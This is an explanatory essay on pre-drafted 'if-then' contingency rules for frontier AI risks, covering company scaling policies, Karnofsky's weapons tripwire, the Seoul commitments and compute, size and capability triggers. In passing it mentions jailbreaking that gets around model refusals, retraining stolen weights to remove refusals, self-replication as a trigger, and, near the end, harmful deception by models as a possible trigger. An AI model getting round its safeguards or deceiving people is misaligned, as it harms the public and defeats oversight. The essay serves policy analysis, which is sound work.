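# Pre-drafted contingency rules for fast-moving AI risks

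## What a pre-drafted contingency rule is

A pre-drafted contingency rule is a rule written before a risk arrives that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Until then, it imposes few or no duties. Since 2023, AI companies have published such rules as promises about what they will do if their models become able to do certain dangerous things. Researchers and legislators have since proposed writing similar rules into law. Finance, public health, asylum law and public budgeting used rules of this kind before AI companies did.

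Most of the AI versions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Sixteen companies made joint safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The text of those promises, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition is relative, so the set of models it covers changes as the technology advances. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without going through the developer. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified, usually dangerous, task. It may be as simple as a set of biology questions, or as elaborate as an experiment comparing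 participants who have the model's help with participants who don't.

### The five parts

A contingency rule states what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger condition holds, what measures it requires, whom it binds and how it ends. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, covered all five in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023.

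The trigger is the condition that brings the rule into effect. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and put its own models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as an overall success rate of 50% on a listed set of tasks. An outsider could check whether a model met the 50% threshold, but somebody has to interpret what counts as a "substantial" increase in risk.

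Under this policy, Anthropic decided whether the trigger had been met, using tests that it developed with outside experts and applied to its own models. A law could give that decision to a regulator, a court or a minister. It could also tie the trigger to a published statistic, which would leave very little to judge.

Required measures are what the bound party must do once the trigger condition is met. For level 3, Anthropic promised security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and misuse controls that expert testers had tried hard to break. If its models advanced faster than these protections, the company would pause training or delay release. The policy bound only Anthropic, which kept a formal process for changing the levels in light of new information.

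It is easy to draft a rule without saying how it ends. Anthropic covered this in a footnote, which said that a model at level 3 could later drop to level 2 if defences against, say, biological attack improved, or if the dangerous information became more widely available. Information that had spread through other companies' language models would not count. Without that exception, each developer could have cited the others' models as a reason to relax its own precautions.

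Anthropic drafted its policy only one step ahead of the technology. It left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a model at level 3, because definitions written years ahead would "almost certainly not stand the test of time".

### A worked example: expert advice on weapons

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind these policies in 2023. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, he worked through a single rule in detail. He called such rules if-then commitments and gave them a general form: if a model has a dangerous capability X, its developer must already have matching protections Y, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them.

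His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make a weapon that could cause mass casualties, and only a small fraction of them would want to. Anyone with access to a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would no longer need that expertise.

Karnofsky's trigger, which he calls a "tripwire", is a model's ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes roughly define the actor as someone who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise or experience in the field. A substantial chance is, for instance, anything above 10%. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but as one point of reference he cited estimates for the Covid-19 pandemic, which include 7 to 13 million excess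 deaths.

Once a model has this capability, the developer has to meet two requirements. For deployment safety, it may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. For weight security, it may store the model only where a terrorist or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should neither deploy nor even keep the model until it can. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear, before the model has the full capability.

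Safeguards on a deployed model offer little protection if someone can steal its weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, which is known as jailbreaking. Even if a developer completely prevented jailbreaking, a thief with the weights could retrain the model to remove the refusals. The same reasoning applies to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Karnofsky saw a case for forbidding open release above the threshold but treated the question as unsettled, since open models also bring large benefits.

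In the ideal capability evaluation for this trigger, researchers would give novices of the kind described basic equipment and access to the model, give a control group only the equipment, and count the successes. Nobody could run this experiment, if only because a success would mean a released weapon. Developers instead use safer substitutes, most often sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would be one. A developer can therefore add a safety buffer, so that the required measures begin when the evaluations suggest the capability is near. To check deployment safety, Karnofsky proposed a dedicated team that would try to extract the dangerous advice and approve the safeguards only if the team failed.

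The if-then formula names a trigger and the required measures, and leaves the rest of the rule to be filled in. Karnofsky wrote his example so that either a company or a regulator could adopt it, so it doesn't specify who is bound. For a judge, he looked to outside auditors and eventually to regulation, but neither was yet established. He didn't say when the rule would end, but in an appendix he suggests that tight enough control over key materials and technologies might make such weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. The rule would then have lost its purpose.

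### Four forms

Contingency rules differ in their legal force and in the number of decisions that stand between the condition and the required measures.

| Form | Legal force while dormant | What must happen once the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company commitment | None of its own | The company does what it promised |
| Automatic trigger | Enacted law | Nothing further: the duties begin by operation of law |
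| Discretionary activation | Enacted law | An official or body decides to switch the rule on |
| Shelf draft | None | A legislature or government enacts the text |

Anthropic's policy is a voluntary commitment. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known call for automatic triggers in AI law. It proposes policies that take effect when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would begin automatically if AI advanced rapidly and relax if progress slowed, so the same measurement would govern both changes. Only the legal effect is automatic, but someone still has to determine whether AI has reached a capability milestone, which can be harder and more contested than the decision the trigger replaces.

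Bengio and colleagues also listed powers that governments should be prepared to use on exceptionally capable systems, including licensing their development, restricting their autonomy in key societal roles, and halting development in response to "worrying capabilities". If a legislature enacted those powers today and left an agency to decide when capabilities had become worrying enough, the result would be a rule with discretionary activation. If a ministry instead drafted the same provisions as a bill and kept it on file, the result would be a shelf draft. A shelf draft saves drafting time, but it still needs a vote, which nobody is obliged to hold.

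The if-then structure can also be used in agreements between states. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies it to a treaty that states would agree to in advance and that would become active if red-line capabilities appeared.

### How contingency rules differ from their neighbours

Ordinary regulations also contain conditions, but nobody has yet met the condition in a contingency rule, and it may never arise. A building code may require sprinklers in buildings above a certain height. Tall buildings already exist when officials write the code, and inspectors enforce it from the first day. The distinction is not sharp, because someone has to watch for the condition in a contingency rule, and that duty usually applies at once. In Karnofsky's example, a developer would run capability evaluations from the start. He expected people who doubt the danger to see the commitment as requiring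 little more than that.

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. A rule with only a sunset clause binds immediately, whereas a contingency rule binds only once its trigger is met. A single law can contain both, and a contingency rule with no natural ending may need a sunset clause.

Under general emergency powers, a government declares an emergency and then chooses its measures within any limits the law sets. Under discretionary activation, an official also chooses when to act, but the measures are already written. The more specific the required measures are, the more the two approaches differ. Karnofsky observed that Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, set out dangerous capability levels and a range of mitigations but left the company to match them case by case. A rule this loose determines when to respond but leaves much of the response to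 be improvised.

A precautionary ban prohibits development until someone supplies evidence of safety, whereas a contingency rule allows it until someone finds evidence of danger. *Taking control (2023)*, a set of policy proposals written before that year's UK AI Safety Summit, argues for the precautionary approach. It rejects voluntary "responsible scaling" as insufficient and would require developers of advanced AI to provide affirmative evidence of safety.

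The two defaults become more alike once a rule has taken effect. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to deploy a level-3 model until thorough testing had found no risk of catastrophe, which amounts to a precautionary ban on models above a threshold. The defaults also become more alike when tests are inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies treated uncertainty as sufficient reason to act, without having shown that the danger was real. A rule applied in that way is considerably more cautious than its if-then wording suggests.

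### From the 2023 policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic credited the framework behind its policy to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and to ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR. A week after the policy took effect, the group published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The group thought a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits correspond to the trigger, protections and response to the required measures, and evaluation and accountability to the judge's work. The list leaves out the bound party, which was always the developer, and the end of the rule.

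METR also gave an early version of the weapons example. A developer that could not secure the weights of a dangerous model was to protect them as well as possible and build no more such models until its security improved. Karnofsky's later version is stricter because the developer must not store the model at all. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023, after feedback from worried readers, it edited the page to clarify that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation.

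The phrase "if-then commitments" was in print by the same autumn. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major AI companies to set out the specific safety measures they would take if specific red-line capabilities appeared in their systems. These commitments were meant to cover the period until regulation was ready. On 20 May 2024, *Science* published a revised version of this 2023 text that added the call for policies that trigger automatically. Use of the phrase has since widened, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to conditional regulations as well as promises.

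Governments took up the idea quickly. Before the summit it hosted in November 2023, the British government was advocating "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed this in a statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and urged all frontier developers to adopt such policies. The next summit, in Seoul, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

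Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. These are promises to write contingency rules, and they leave most of the content to the company. The text in AGORA allows a company to define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use. Home governments and other trusted actors have input "as appropriate", but no outside body decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

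At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' promises led to written policies sooner. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes such policies as conditional red lines, which specify when a company needs stronger security or safety measures. Most of these policies remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of the practice legally required.

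## The argument for writing the rule before the risk arrives

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock, describes how legislators facing a new technology can act too early or too late. Early rules, written with incomplete information, may stifle innovation or lock in poor design, while a government that waits may lose its chance to govern the technology at all. A contingency rule is meant to avoid this dilemma by settling the content early and postponing most of the duties.

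Advocates have made the case for such rules in pieces. Put together, it rests on five premises:

1. The risk can grow faster than legislators can make law.
2. People can specify the right response well enough beforehand.
3. People who disagree about when the risk will come can agree on what to do if it comes.
4. Someone will recognise in time that the condition holds.
5. The people responsible for carrying out the rule will do so.

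The last two premises concern verification and commitment, and Karnofsky was doubtful about both in his Carnegie Endowment primer. He thought it would probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, and he didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. But those doubts matter only if the rule is worth writing, which depends on the first three premises.

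### Can the risk outgrow the law?

Bengio and colleagues pointed out that society took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and argued that decades could be too long for AI. They reported that, as of 2024, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplying the three rates gives roughly a tenfold annual increase in the effective computing power behind a leading model.

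In the same year, Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, considered what would happen if legislators waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took 24 months to pass a law. That is fairly quick for lawmaking, but at the rates above, effective computing power would grow about a hundredfold in that time. Effective computing power measures inputs, and danger would not necessarily rise in proportion to it.

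Two recent laws took much longer than 24 months. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendment as the first formal set of changes since the Act's adoption. Some other high-risk systems, including AI built into medical devices and machinery, now have until 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities.

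The American example is a law on reporting cyberattacks. Congress passed it after major incidents such as the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Nobody had to be persuaded that the risk was real. President Biden signed the law on 15 March 2022 (Cleary Gottlieb, 2024). It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has issued a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November, more than four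 and a half years after the signing. At that point, only federal civilian agencies were required to report incidents.

AI changed a great deal while CISA was turning its draft into a final rule. In September 2024, Karnofsky judged that even the best models did not seem close to his weapons tripwire. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons were inconclusive. In a June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, OpenAI reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI was speeding up AI development. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met.

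Lawmakers can act faster. The amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, that ban applies from 2 December 2026, a little over four months after the amendment took effect. The harm was already familiar, and a flat prohibition needs less technical groundwork than a system of risk management. A risk is therefore most likely to arrive before the law where the response depends on technical standards and new institutions, as most proposals for frontier AI do.

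Much of the delay in both cases came after the legislature finished. The EU took about three years to agree on the Act and will take at least another three to apply the high-risk duties. In the American case, the whole delay since March 2022 has come from implementation. If a legislature enacts a contingency rule but leaves the definitions and test procedures for later, the trigger could be met while an agency is still consulting on what the words mean. Writing the rule early will save the expected time only if someone writes those details in advance too.

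### Can anyone specify the response beforehand?

Karnofsky wrote that one limitation of if-then commitments is that risks are hard to foresee. The risks that get attention today may matter less than ones nobody has thought of, and many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. He called the work "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough to contain them.

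He replied that useful rules don't require perfect foresight, because many different threats call for similar measures, such as strong security for model weights. Preventing theft of the weights helps whether the model's dangerous skill is weapons advice or hacking, and it would plausibly help against risks not yet identified. This is convincing for weight security but less so as a general answer, because securing the weights does little about a danger that arises inside the company, for instance from a model that speeds up AI research.

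Writing the response early also helps because the protections take time to build. A company that estimates when it will reach a tripwire can work backwards from that date to decide whom to hire and what to develop. Karnofsky cited Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had needed to greatly expand hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its level-3 standard in time. Even an imperfect rule can help with this planning if it points engineers in roughly the right direction.

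Karnofsky limited the idea to dangers for which prevention is feasible and important, typically a small number of discrete catastrophes. For risks that build up through many smaller incidents, he thought it might be better to watch for trouble and react. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary for a Harvard law journal's online digest, would go much further. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislators to pass laws now for a whole range of possible futures, including gradual social changes. Besides triggers, such as a set benchmark score, these laws would use two devices:

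- A decision tree assigns different responses to different outcomes. Job losses might bring extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage, while job growth might bring better sick leave and fewer corporate subsidies.
- A sliding scale adjusts a measure continuously, so that taxes on the wealthy would rise as incomes became more unequal.

Skladany expects these laws to let politicians act before problems grow, to make them think through scenarios they would otherwise put off, and to give AI companies advance notice of how the rules will change. He thinks voluntary if-then commitments don't go far enough because they don't apply to every developer, carry no penalties and let private companies decide how much safety is enough.

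Parts of this programme are much easier to specify than others. Governments already measure employment and know how to pay unemployment benefits, so a legislature could draft the unemployment branch of the tree today. But Skladany also suggests requiring models to give deliberately suboptimal answers as they become more powerful, in case they pursue goals their users did not intend. The main support for this is a thought experiment about an AI that uses up the world's resources making paperclips. That is a weak basis for imposing a legal duty on an industry whose products may work differently by the time the duty begins.

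The same unevenness appears in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines what it would take to implement each provision. Congress could introduce transparency duties quickly because published company frameworks and existing laws supply templates. Evaluations for loss of control or recursive self-improvement would be harder to introduce because there is no agreed way to measure either. OpenAI's text also never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Khan compares this with the cyber-incident law, which still has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after its passage.

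In 2024, even supporters of if-then commitments thought it was too early to put specific ones into law. Karnofsky imagined that the relevant practices might be mature enough for regulation in about two years. Transformer favoured a middle course, in which governments would make companies write commitments and follow them, but offer only guidance on the content. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 took this approach, but the governor vetoed it.

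A rule written early may also preserve the assumptions of its time. The Commission proposed the AI Act a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, and the rules for general-purpose models were added later, during the negotiations. Like the US executive order of 2023, the Act used the amount of training computation to decide which models to cover. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, complained that the thresholds chosen had no solid evidence behind them. Such errors are probably harder to find in a rule that nobody yet has to follow, because it generates very few of the complaints, court cases and compliance records that show where a rule in force is wrong.

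Skladany answers that legislators can always amend the law. The EU's experience only partly supports this, since it amended the Act in the final week before the high-risk duties were due, largely to postpone them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic limited the problem by planning only one level ahead. Winter and Bullock would decide even less in advance. They want governments to prepare to regulate without yet settling on the regulation, by building institutions that can test models, gathering information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, and using definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers.

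That approach avoids locking in a bad rule, but it leaves the hardest choices for when there is least time to make them. It also gives considerable discretion to the body that updates the definitions, which Khan warns is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. Bengio and colleagues combined elements of both approaches. They wanted requirements that begin automatically, alongside expert institutions with the authority to act swiftly, because they too feared "quickly outdated, inflexible laws". On the evidence so far, the measures most worth fixing in advance are those that would help against many threats, with officials free to revise the technical definitions under a set procedure.

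### Can people who disagree about timing agree on a rule?

Bengio and colleagues proposed automatic triggers because they wanted policies that would be "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". People who think AI will progress rapidly can support a rule with such triggers because they expect it to require strict safeguards soon, while people who think progress will be slow can support it because they expect it to impose little burden for a long time. Transformer called if-then commitments "worldview-agnostic" for the same reason.

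Bommasani and colleagues, seventeen researchers mostly at American universities, reached a similar idea from a more cautious starting point. Writing in September 2024 amid the dispute over SB 1047, they argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, and that scientific understanding of AI's risks was still quite limited. In the meantime, they proposed that researchers and policymakers draw up a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policy responses. Even people who disagreed about how likely AI was to increase large-scale cyberattacks might make progress on what to do if it did.

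The work would have four milestones. The first two would be a list of the ways AI could cause harm and research on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing technologies such as search engines. The last two would be a list of possible policy interventions and the blueprint itself. The blueprint would have no legal force, so it would be closer to notes for a shelf draft than to a law with automatic triggers.

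The names on the proposal suggest that the idea appeals to people who disagree about AI risk. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had also put her name to Bengio and colleagues' call for automatic triggers. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had argued, in a book with Sayash Kapoor, that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful. But they agreed only that somebody should match conditions with responses, and did not match any themselves. Agreeing on specific responses would be harder. Legislators who accept that mass unemployment would require action would still disagree about Skladany's options, because they already disagree about taxing the rich and a universal wage.

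Some who want stronger regulation see the approach as an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) called the four milestones "unworkably vague" and said it was unclear what would meet them. For example, a public database of AI risks existed before the proposal and arguably satisfied the first. If nobody can tell when the preparatory work is finished, opponents of regulation can always say that it is not. Casper and colleagues traced this tactic through earlier disputes. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer called the science too uncertain to justify drastic action on climate change.

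Casper and colleagues also argued that a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before its tenth launch ended in disaster in 1986, and those successes had contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. This is a serious problem for any rule that takes effect only after a demonstrated harm, since the first demonstration might be the catastrophe that the rule was supposed to prevent. A capability trigger can take effect earlier, but only if someone is looking for the capability. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted governments to start with rules that produce evidence, especially rules on transparency and accountability. A contingency rule can produce some of this evidence if it makes developers test and report from the first day, but the criticism applies to a rule that requires nothing until evidence appears and obliges nobody to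 look for it.

The opposite complaint is that such rules regulate speculative risks. Casper and colleagues quoted several versions of it. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to understand AI's marginal risks before departing from existing regulation. He thought people were still discussing those risks in terms of "research questions and hypotheticals".

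A contingency rule partly answers this, because people can decide what should happen if a danger appears without estimating its probability, and the expensive duties begin only once there is evidence. The duty to run evaluations, however, starts at once. Casado's objection also concerns more than timing. Someone might accept that a model will soon be able to answer difficult questions about pathogens, but doubt that this adds much to what a search engine provides. That person would reject the rule no matter how distant its trigger seemed. Karnofsky acknowledged that some people consider it futile to weigh the costs and benefits of innovation in advance at all.

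He similarly conceded that no rule of this type was likely to be conservative enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent, because tests can miss capabilities and later improvements can add new ones to an existing model. Bengio and colleagues shared some of that worry. They rejected treating powerful systems as "safe unless proven unsafe" and wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by making safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits.

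They thought that safety cases, too, could win support from people who disagree about how advanced AI will become, because it is easier to show that a less capable system is safe. The burden on developers would rise with the capabilities of their models, without anyone having to choose a threshold. But every frontier developer would have to make a safety case from the beginning, even if its models had shown no sign of danger, and opponents of speculative regulation want to avoid that.

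## How a trigger is defined

A contingency rule needs a threshold, unlike a safety case, which a developer can make without one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule based on a measured quantity, such as the computation used to train a model. Anyone who exceeds a fixed value faces more scrutiny. The report calls all thresholds imperfect because they set a sharp boundary even though most risks rise gradually, and because lawmakers have to pick something they can measure even when they can't fully measure the danger.

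A good trigger tracks the risk, is measurable, gives a result early enough to act on, and can't easily be gamed by the party it binds. None of the seven kinds of trigger compared below passes all four tests.

| Trigger | Tracks the risk | Measurable | Early enough | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less over time | Yes, from the developer's records | Yes, before training | Partly |
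| Developer size | Loosely | Yes, from accounts | Yes | Mostly |
| Measured capability | Closely | With difficulty | Only with a safety buffer | Only if someone must look |
| Observed behaviour | Closely | If someone monitors the model | Sometimes | Only if someone must look |
| Incidents or harm | Directly | Yes, if people report them | Too late for a first catastrophe | Partly |
| Rate of progress | Broadly | Only with an agreed index | With a lag | Partly |
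| Another actor's conduct | Indirectly | Partly | No | No |

### Training compute

Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, the 2023 executive order, which the next administration revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and SB 1047 used the same figure.

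A developer has to budget for computing power, so it knows before training begins whether a model will cross the compute threshold. Data centre operators can also see large training jobs. This makes compute easy to check for anyone with access to the records. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying what developers report, and that developers might split a training run across reporting boundaries.

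Outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute. In mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and another 22 that it couldn't confidently place below it. Where developers had published too little, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

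The larger problem is that a threshold fixed at a certain number of operations tracks risk less well over time. The compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier soon covers many models that are well behind it. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission had not committed to updating its threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

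A capable model can also stay below a training-compute threshold. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. These models do their extra computation when someone uses them, and none of the compute thresholds discussed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) include it. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

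Even the amount of computation used in training is becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that had to be restarted. If a model keeps learning after its release, all of its use might count as training. Lawmakers could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and every answer would give developers another way to keep a model just under the threshold.

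According to *The Closing Window* (2026), compute thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Better methods for training across many small clusters would undermine the first condition, and more efficient algorithms undermine the second. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26, as some researchers propose, would exempt models that no longer need scrutiny but would also let more small, capable models escape it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an easy first filter to find models that need a closer look.

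### Developer size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise the figure less often. Nobody would need to decide which operations belong to a training run or when an altered model becomes a new one. The duties could also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

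A company might spread its spending across subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one, for instance in banking and labour law, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities could spread to models far behind the frontier, whose makers spend much less, and they admit they have no very good answer to that problem.

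Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic measures of company size. A threshold based on headcount could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with influential models, while covering a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would exclude the huge firm, but it could still miss a developer that spends little.

Another limitation of using company size as a trigger is that a company can reach $1 billion because its budget grows, whether or not its models have become dangerous. Size can determine whether a company must run tests and report the results, but more burdensome measures need a trigger tied more closely to the danger.

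### Measured capability

Most company frameworks use capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the higher of two thresholds, called Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability. It had rated its earlier models no higher than the level below.

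Companies differ in how much their trigger definitions leave open to interpretation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares them. Google's cyber threshold refers to "sufficient uplift" for attacks that would add expected harm "at severe scale". Magic, a smaller developer, asks among other things whether a malicious but talented computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure, given the model's help, three months and $1 million of computing. A tester could design an experiment from Magic's wording, but someone would first have to decide what counts as "sufficient" and "severe" in Google's. Meta starts with harmful outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, and works back to the capabilities that would make them possible. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds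 to be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

Most companies have not explained how they chose the capabilities on their lists. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for making the choice:

1. A plausible threat model connects the capability to a risk beyond those that society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk could require difficult measures. If cheap ones would do, developers can adopt them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without waiting for a trigger.
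3. The potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

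The damage criterion excludes harms that society would contain after a few early incidents. If AI made fraud much easier, for example, banks would probably invest more in detection before the losses became enormous. Karnofsky ended up with six candidates. Two are helping novices make basic chemical and biological weapons and helping moderately resourced states develop advanced ones. Another two concern cyberattacks, and the last two are far cheaper mass persuasion and the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of the other risks, and he stressed that no one had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the six.

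Limit evals are meant for models that do well on the easier substitute tests. For the weapons tripwire, a limit eval might require the model to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Researchers can then build cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires, since a model that fails those would presumably fail the full task too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless, but no practical test would remain to show it. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

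Capability triggers track the risk more closely than compute triggers do, but they depend on test results, which arrive later. A developer can't test a model before it exists, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that capabilities are hardest to determine during training, when some of the dangers may first appear. They also argue that if a law applied only to developers whose models had dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A duty to test from the first day reduces this problem.

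### Observed behaviour and actual harm

A trigger could depend on what a model has done, including things nobody asked for, rather than on its capabilities, meaning what it can do if asked. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a robust tendency towards harmful deception as a possible future trigger, but in 2025 they considered it disputed whether experiments on deception reliably predicted behaviour in real use.

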